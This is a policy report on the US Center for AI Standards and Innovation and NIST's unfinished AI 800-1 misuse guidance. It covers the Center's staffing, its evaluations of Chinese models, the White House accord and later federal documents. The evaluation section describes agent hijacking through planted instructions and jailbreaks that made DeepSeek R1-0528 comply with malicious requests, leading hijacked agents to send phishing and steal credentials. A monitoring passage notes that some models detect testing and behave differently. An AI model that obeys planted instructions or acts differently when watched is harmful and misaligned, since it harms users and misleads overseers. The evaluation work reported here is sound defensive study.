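Tom's Hardware reported that the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a director of the office and former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Chris Fall replaced him. Congress had not given the office a permanent legal basis, which may have made long projects harder to plan. This also helps explain how Lutnick could reshape the office by announcement.

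Burns's removal in 2026 came about a year after comments on the second draft closed, so it cannot explain why the work stalled in 2025. The Action Plan's call to recruit leading researchers suggests the administration wanted more experts at CAISI, but the plan sought the same for NIST, the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

The stronger evidence against this explanation is that the office kept publishing. NIST's news list includes AI 800-3, AI 800-4 and many model evaluations. Even without a general staff shortage, CAISI may have lost the people who knew AI 800-1 best, but the news list doesn't show whether it did.

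#### Officials distrusted guidance that works like regulation

Biden's planned reporting duty would have given NIST's voluntary guidance some force, so an administration opposed to regulation might object to the guidance itself. Lutnick's complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security" supports this explanation, as does the budget office's review, which covers guidance documents as well as binding rules.

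The administration was not consistent about this, however. The first of Lutnick's six tasks is to develop guidelines and best practices. Trump's advisers also wrote that a lack of clear "governance and risk mitigation standards" was one reason large organizations were slow to adopt AI.

They also supported evaluations, which could lead to regulation too. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations but that its findings could prompt other agencies to do so. The White House encouraged this by suggesting that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

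Officials could have told NIST to withdraw AI 800-1 if they had considered it harmful, much as they told NIST to revise the Risk Management Framework, but they did not do so publicly. They may have distrusted the draft only enough to discourage anyone from proposing a final version. That would leave little trace in public documents, so it is hard to confirm or rule out.

#### CAISI had other priorities

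The Action Plan is the best evidence for this explanation. The White House named CAISI in sixteen recommendations and did not ask it to finish AI 800-1. An office with that much other work could neglect the drafts without anyone deciding to drop them. Congress also came to see the office mainly as a testing body. The House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) describes it as a hub of technical expertise that tests and evaluates the most advanced American and foreign models.

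Citing the Action Plan, NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organizations it had set up to support AISI's work, The National reported. The consortium would continue some of its earlier work, but its six task groups would concentrate on measurement science and evaluation.

CAISI kept its emphasis on testing after it was renamed. By mid-November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same six tasks, almost unchanged except for "SI" in place of "AI", and four of them mentioned evaluations. But guidelines were still first on the list, so the Center could have taken up AI 800-1 at any time without going outside its mission.

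Of the four explanations, competing priorities best fits the public evidence. It would explain why the Center published other guidance but left AI 800-1 alone, and why NIST did not withdraw the drafts. The revocation probably made it easier to neglect AI 800-1 by removing the original order to finish it. The evidence is indirect, because a list of assigned work doesn't show why officials left something out. A private instruction to stop work on AI 800-1 would also be consistent with the public record.

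## What the Center tested and published from August 2025 to September 2026

The Center's main public activity in the fourteen months after the AI Action Plan was testing AI models. It tested American models under agreements with their developers and kept most of the results private, but it published detailed reports on Chinese models. It also released three more documents in the AI 800 series, all about measuring or monitoring AI systems. The Center lost two directors in this period, and in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments.

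### Agreements with American developers

AISI made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and the Center renegotiated them after it was renamed. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the two partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). On 5 May 2026 the Center announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

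NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes agreements that let the Center test models before and after release and do research with the developers. The companies often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can measure what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its protections. A test of the public version would partly measure how often the model refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they comment on the work through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the Center convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where agencies could use information about weapons and attackers that they cannot make public.

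NIST reported that the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased advanced models. It did not break the figure down by company or say how many evaluations AISI had done before June 2025. NIST had posted only three evaluation reports since the renaming, all on Chinese models, so outsiders could check little of the total.

Developers do not have to act on the Center's findings, and NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary. The best-documented improvements date from September 2025. The Center and UK AISI had tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including safeguards against misuse, and the companies corrected weaknesses the testers found. Both companies published blog posts about these changes, which NIST called "concrete security improvements" in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). NIST also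 said that the Center had been helping American developers in this area for a year, so the work began at AISI under President Biden.

There is less public evidence that the Center influenced later models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 Transformer article in favor of a stronger Center, reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the Center found. The comparison may understate the Center's work, because companies choose what to include in these documents and could not describe classified tests.

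### Published evaluations of Chinese models

The Action Plan had asked the Center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. It published five such reports between September 2025 and July 2026, the last of them jointly with UK AISI:

| Models | Developer | Published | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | 30 September 2025 | Capabilities, cost, resistance to attack, censorship, adoption |
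| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 12 December 2025 | Capabilities, censorship, adoption |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | Capabilities, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Capabilities, resistance to attack, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 | Cyber capabilities, with a finding on safeguards |

All five reports rely mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

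#### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 in 2025

In September 2025 the Center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and the Center had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One American model also cost 35% less on average for a similar level of performance.

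The Center then tested how well the models resisted attacks. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the Center used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model stop refusing requests, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

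The second pair of figures is more relevant to misuse because it concerns users who want the model to do harm. But it is based on only one jailbreaking technique, so it does not show how either group would do against a more determined attacker.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick emphasized competition when he presented the results, saying that "American AI dominates". The Center also found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Despite these weaknesses, downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

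CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. It beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. On politically sensitive questions, it followed about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI did not report testing the model's safeguards against misuse.

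#### How the Center measured an eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. V4 Pro came close to the leading models on several well-known benchmarks but fell well behind on three that DeepSeek had not reported:

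| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard cybersecurity puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |

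DeepSeek's report omits the tests in the last three rows. The Center kept the PortBench tasks private, and outsiders have had only limited access to the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so a large drop in score on unpublished ones is a warning sign. It isn't proof, because DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests on which its model did best. The Center guarded against selective reporting in its own evaluation by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Its cyber score for V4 Pro is partly an estimate, since the model ran on only some of the tasks.

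To turn these scores into a period of time, the Center used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. The Center treats each model as a student and each task as a question. A model has a capability θ and a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

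p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and a better chance the further its capability exceeds the difficulty. The Center found the capability and difficulty values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. It then scaled capability so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

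The method gives each model a single capability score across very different subjects, which can hide differences that matter for misuse. When the Center evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer, it fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a model from six months before its release, but in cyber it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The overall figure would have misled anyone trying to estimate how soon attackers could download a strong hacking tool.

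V4 Pro also weakened the 2025 claim that Chinese models cost more. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks the Center compared. The Center's decision to publish a result unfavorable to American companies is a point in favor of its independence.

#### Tests of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful of the five reports for understanding misuse, because the Center tested what the model would agree to do separately from what it could do. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

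The Center tested GLM-5.2 with 30 cyber requests that had a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, then repeated them with publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required writing working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. The Center scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

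GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against it, although the Center's automated search for new attacks found one that worked sooner than it did for the closed American models.

Part of the difference in safeguards comes from the way companies distribute their models. The Center tested the American models as the public receives them, including any separate filters that developers run on their own servers. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who had downloaded it might. It warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as the results indicate.

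#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, each based on a real flaw in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Center's own GLM-5.2 report gives 21.4%, so small differences on this test should not be given much weight. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which would let an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

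The testers also ran Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than most real networks. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack.

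Such findings help estimate marginal risk because they indicate what an attacker can already do with a model that anyone can download. Developers received them as test results, without advice on how to respond.

### Three more documents in the AI 800 series

NIST continued the series that began with AI 800-1. In January 2026 it released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are tests that software runs and scores. The draft is for people who run such tests, and it focuses more on the quality of the tests than on the dangers a company should test for. NIST's list of AI news from November 2026 includes AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 but no final version of AI 800-2, so AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft too.

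AI 800-3 is also for evaluators and covers statistics. According to NIST's summary, it argues that evaluations of language models are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly choose a statistical model for analyzing the results. Suppose a chatbot answers 24 of 30 questions correctly. An evaluator who cares only about those 30 questions can report 80%. If the questions are a sample from a much larger set, the evaluator also needs to report a margin of error, which is wide with 30 questions. The same problem arises in safeguard tests, and the Center's own set of malicious cyber requests had 30 items. The advice is not specific to misuse, but a developer could use it to decide how far to trust a test of dangerous capabilities.

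AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the subject of the misuse guidance. The Center published it in March 2026. It covers what developers and companies that use AI should watch for after a system goes into service. Tests before release take place in controlled conditions, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some models have also detected that they were being tested and may behave differently in real use, which limits the Center's own evaluations too.

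The Center held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and excerpts from the papers went into the same categories. The result was six kinds of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
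- human factors, such as how transparent the system is to its users;
- security, which covers both attacks on the system and misuse of it;
- compliance with regulations and directives;
- large-scale impacts on people.

Misuse therefore takes up half of one category out of six. For each category, Rao and colleagues list gaps, barriers and open questions, including weak sharing of information about incidents, the difficulty of spotting deceptive behavior, and who should do the monitoring and how often. They do not recommend a set of practices, and they report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods. The unfinished drafts of AI 800-1 had already begun to provide such guidance on monitoring misuse after release.

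The timing also helps explain what happened to AI 800-1. The workshops began within weeks of the March 2025 deadline for comments on its second draft, so the office had the staff to start a new project when it could have been revising AI 800-1. The new project passed NIST's editorial review by February 2026. This supports the view that the Center's priorities had changed, although a literature review is much easier to approve than advice that might lead a company to delay a product.

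### The consortium and other partners

The last of the three workshops drew on NIST's consortium of outside organizations. After NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, one of its six task groups took on chemical and biological security, the subject of the longest appendix in AI 800-1. All six groups focus on measurement and evaluation, so this one seems more likely to produce tests than recommendations about who should have access to a dangerous capability.

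NIST's list of the Center's news from June 2026 includes a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Under the memorandum, the Center supports evaluations of AI that federal agencies may buy through a program called USAi. These evaluations could have more practical effect than most of the Center's other work, because suppliers that want federal business have a reason to care about the results. The list also includes an initiative to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another.

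### Money, staff and directors

The Center did all this with a small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts the Center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million, so the outlets differ only over whether to count the loan.

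AI 800-4 had eight authors, four of whom had left NIST by the time it came out in March 2026. The Associated Press also reported departures. Given this turnover, some of the people who wrote AI 800-1 may have left too. Transformer describes the Center's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington and names Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June 2026, would give the Center a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers could not go higher because House rules bar a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A separate draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, but they had not introduced it by July. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that with $20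 million the Center could do roughly what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

The Center's leadership changed twice within four months. Collin Burns was removed in April 2026 after four days as director, according to Tom's Hardware, Transformer and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the administration did not give a reason. Arvind Raman, who oversees NIST, took over temporarily. In November the Center still had no permanent director.

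### The missing announcement and the halt on publication

The Commerce Department's page about the May announcement on Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared within a week. On 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the Center's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department and the White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

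The following month, Hindustan Times carried a Wall Street Journal story, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In it, people familiar with the matter said White House officials had told the Center to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. NIST's e-mail bulletin with the text of the announcement was still online in June, but NIST left the agreements out of its lists of news in both June and November.

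The agreements seem to have survived. The Journal reported that the Center was still evaluating models internally, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that testing of frontier models continued.

The Journal reported in the same story that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of advanced models. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing.

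Transformer and the Associated Press later also reported the halt. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser that he had heard reports of the halt, and asked them to let the Center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing results helps researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office. He supported the security agencies' role and wanted them to work alongside the Center.

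The halt was only partial. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July on its cover but includes a figure from 17 July, so the Center must have released it more than a month after the reported order. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed within days, and NIST updated it on 12 August. Officials may have lifted the order for a time, or they may have made an exception for Chinese models, which the administration wanted Americans to distrust. The public would have lost little under such an exception, since every model evaluation NIST had posted since the renaming covered Chinese systems.

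By November the Associated Press was describing the Center as having stopped publishing research. NIST's list of AI news from that month includes no model evaluation after Kimi K3, but it does include a new document on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. So if the instruction was still in force, it applied to test results and not to guidance, and it cannot explain the state of AI 800-1. Comments on the second draft had also closed fifteen months before the reported halt.

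### The Center's influence on decisions

The administration made its most important decisions about American models in 2026 with little reference to the Center. In June, citing national security, the Commerce Department made Anthropic stop offering its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign users. The Center seems to have tested the models only days before Anthropic took them offline, Transformer reported, and Fall attended technical meetings with the company. But the outcome depended on a contest among senior officials and advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks.

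In July the White House also left the Center out of Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate software vulnerability reports across agencies, although the Commerce Department took part. But Transformer reported that the Center was expected to have a "crucial" role in new voluntary standards for AI models that the White House was still working on.

Some companies wanted the Center to have more power. In a June policy paper, OpenAI called for giving it more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the quality of the Center's testing. OpenAI's support may also reflect a preference for a civilian office it already knows over security agencies that could hold up a release. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the deployment of new models.

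Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the Center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees could alter or suppress the Center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the Center more attention and perhaps more money.

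## Which parts of the drafts had a federal successor by late 2026

By early December 2026, federal agencies had published or begun work on documents that touch on most of the seven objectives in AI 800-1. These documents mainly cover testing models, securing the computers that run them and handling incidents. No known federal document advises developers on how to judge a model's misuse risk before release and reduce it, which was the core of the second draft.

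### A new term for AI and a new name for the Center

President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term isn't limited to very advanced systems and would cover a spam filter. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it includes everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

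The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was using the new name by 16 October, when it published a document with two security agencies.

Trump's order does not change the status of AI 800-1. It does not require agencies to alter documents they had already issued, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). NIST updated its main AI web page the day after the order. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the new term as its title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

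In November the Center released a draft on evaluation as SP 2400-801, outside the AI 800 series. NIST may have chosen a new series because the old one has "AI" in its name. If so, it could also publish the final version of AI 800-1 under another title and number, and anyone watching only for the old number might miss it.

The order could have a larger effect by leading to a change in the legal definition of AI. Trump told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to send him proposed wording for a federal definition of super intelligence by 28 November and to say whether it should modify or replace that definition. Trump did not say whether he would publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the legal definition. According to Wiley, the laws that a new definition could affect include those that authorize NIST's AI standards work. A narrower definition could therefore reduce the range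 of systems on which Congress has told NIST to write guidelines.

### The White House accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Center test its models, was not among the signatories. The accord is voluntary and has four layers, which Arnold & Porter summarizes:

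- controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

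The accord's three example areas are the same three that the second draft of AI 800-1 covers in its appendices. The signatories also promised more outside scrutiny than AISI had recommended, because the second draft did not provide for anyone to inspect a developer's records.

But an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" has to know what the company intended. The four layers include neither a maximum acceptable level of risk nor a way to decide which safeguards a given capability needs. A company could set itself a modest goal, meet it and pass the audit.

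The accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will do themselves some of the work that AISI had started. On 2 November, Arnold & Porter was still advising clients to watch for these standards.

The firm thinks the accord could have legal consequences even though it is voluntary. If a signatory breaks its promises, regulators or private parties could accuse it of unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a public company if its conduct showed it had misled investors. The signatories wrote that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the four layers, and that it may make sense to put them into law "over time".

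### Testing before release under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, the June order that called for a classified cyber benchmark, brings the government closer to judging models before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the intended process. The agencies that develop the benchmark also set a threshold, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed it and counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can work with the government to find out whether a model in development would qualify. They would then give the government access to covered models, and selected partners could use them to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

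NIST is only consulted on the benchmark. The process covers only cyber capabilities, and its purpose is to classify a model and arrange access to it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold learns that the government considers it powerful, but the order contains no advice on which safeguards would be adequate.

Outsiders cannot use the benchmark as a yardstick either. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the public will not know the threshold or how consistently officials apply it, and that even some of a developer's staff may not know if they lack security clearances.

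Trump had called off a nearly identical order in late May. Lennett reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pressed him overnight to drop it, and Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of the country's lead over China. The version he signed rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The episode gives some support to the view that officials distrust voluntary guidance that might work like regulation. Advice to consider delaying a release would probably have met more resistance than this voluntary testing scheme did.

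### New documents in October and November

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, ExecutiveGov reported. The practices concern AI agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. The agencies count actions directed by an adversary as instructed, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so the practices don't cover deliberate misuse.

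Another NIST project may cover misuse. On 14 May, following a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. That autumn it published a summary and next steps as NIST Internal Report 8621. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Part B, which NIST describes only as a possibility, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has not set deadlines for either part.

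An incident guide that covered only Part A could leave out cases where a chatbot helps a criminal write malware, because nobody has attacked the chatbot itself. Even with Part B, the guide would mainly help organizations respond after an incident.

The workshop participants also said that investigators need records of what users asked and what the system did in response, but that those records may contain sensitive information. Anyone who monitors misuse faces the same problem. NIST plans to study how companies should log and share these records, and may revise its guide to managing computer logs as a result. Participants also wanted contracts to state more clearly who must report an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

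The Center's newest draft, SP 2400-801, concerns "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with a model's help. NIST announced it on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and will take comments until 22 February 2027. Testers often measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use the model, and comparing the results.

Uplift is closely related to marginal risk, but it can also be harmless or useful, as when a model helps a programmer work faster. The draft's usefulness for assessing misuse will depend on how well its advice carries over to dangerous tasks. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they must choose a safer task and argue that success at it indicates something about the dangerous one.

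### The seven objectives compared

The table compares these documents, and others that NIST published earlier, with the objectives of the second draft. The comparison is by subject matter, because most of the documents were not written to replace AI 800-1.

| Objective in the second draft | Later federal documents | Status in early December 2026 | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse risk | Cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Classified; companies take part voluntarily | Threat profiles; chemical and biological misuse |
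| Plan to manage misuse risk | White House accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Matching expected capabilities to safeguards before training |
| Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | SP 800-239 on data-center security; Cyber AI Profile | Both released as drafts | When to hold back development because of the risk of theft |
| Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | AI 800-2 on benchmarks; AI 800-3 on statistics; SP 2400-801 on uplift | Draft; published; draft open for comment | Red-teaming of safeguards |
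| Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | White House accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to release |
| Monitor and respond to misuse | AI 800-4 on monitoring; Internal Report 8621 and the planned update of SP 800-61 | Both reports published; update has no date | Recommended practices for finding and stopping misuse; safe harbor for researchers |
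| Disclose misuse risk management practices | Guidance on public-facing AI documentation | Draft, July 2026 | Regular public reports on misuse and safeguards |

**Identify potential misuse risk.** The cyber benchmark may help the government identify dangerous models, but it does not replace the threat profiles, some of which AISI expected federal agencies to supply. Companies that have testing agreements with the Center may now get similar information privately during classified tests, but other developers do not have that channel.

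**Plan to manage misuse risk.** The accord's controls apply during training and after release, and its four layers do not include the written plan that AISI wanted developers to make beforehand. A company could add such a plan to its internal controls, which would give an outside auditor something specific to check.

The objective of protecting the model from unauthorized access has the clearest successor, SP 800-239, an initial public draft on AI data center security. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The draft covers access, management, computation and data storage for both training and running models. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST treats security as a responsibility shared by data-center operators, their tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators. The draft is voluntary, though federal buyers have written earlier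 NIST security guides into contracts and could do so with this one.

The Cyber AI Profile adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. The part on resisting attacks concerns misuse, but it advises organizations that might be attacked, while AI 800-1 mainly advises the company whose model the attacker might use. These security drafts also have a narrower purpose than AISI's advice to hold back development when the risk of theft is too high.

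**Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments.** NIST has produced the most new guidance on measurement. It collected comments on AI 800-2, the draft on benchmarks, until 31 March 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that NIST considers benchmarks less suitable when people are part of the test. This is often true of misuse, because the result depends on what an attacker does with the model's answers. The uplift draft could fill some of this gap.

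AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and the uplift draft are not guides to red-teaming safeguards. The Center's report on GLM-5.2 shows how it does this kind of work. A developer could copy parts of that method, but the report describes one test of one model and was not written as general advice.

**Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.** The new measurement documents can help a developer better estimate the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, and an auditor under the accord can check that the safeguards work. None of the later documents in the table covers how to use test results to decide whether to release a model.

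The government may give this advice privately. The Center discusses weaknesses with the developers whose models it tests, and Executive Order 14409 provides for collaboration on models still in development. Such advice could be more useful to a company than a general guide because it would concern a particular model. But other developers could not learn from it, and an outside auditor might not be allowed to see it. Developers who want written, public federal advice on this step still have to use the unfinished second draft.

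**Monitor and respond to misuse.** AI 800-4 does not recommend a set of practices. Part B of the incident guide could recommend practices for misuse, but NIST has not committed to writing it. The October practices do not fill this gap because of how the agencies defined an uninstructed action. AISI's proposed safe harbor for outside researchers also has no apparent successor. Weak evaluation methods cannot explain this, because the safe harbor would need little new science.

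**Disclose misuse risk management practices.** NIST's July 2026 draft offers templates for describing AI systems to the public, and a task group in NIST's consortium is developing standard forms for documenting models, datasets and tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Such forms would make companies' disclosures easier to compare, but a common format alone does not provide the regular transparency reports that AISI had also asked for. Under the accord, the people who run and audit the controls report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish those reports.

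## Whether AI developers still cite the drafts

AISI wrote the drafts mainly for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Three of those companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, do not cite AI 800-1 in their current safety frameworks, the published policies that explain which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it then applies. OpenAI and xAI do cite NIST's older and more general AI Risk Management Framework, while Google DeepMind cites nothing from NIST. On its website, Anthropic describes its work with NIST without mentioning the drafts.

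Companies were writing frontier AI safety policies before AISI existed. The first ones appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve that had published one.

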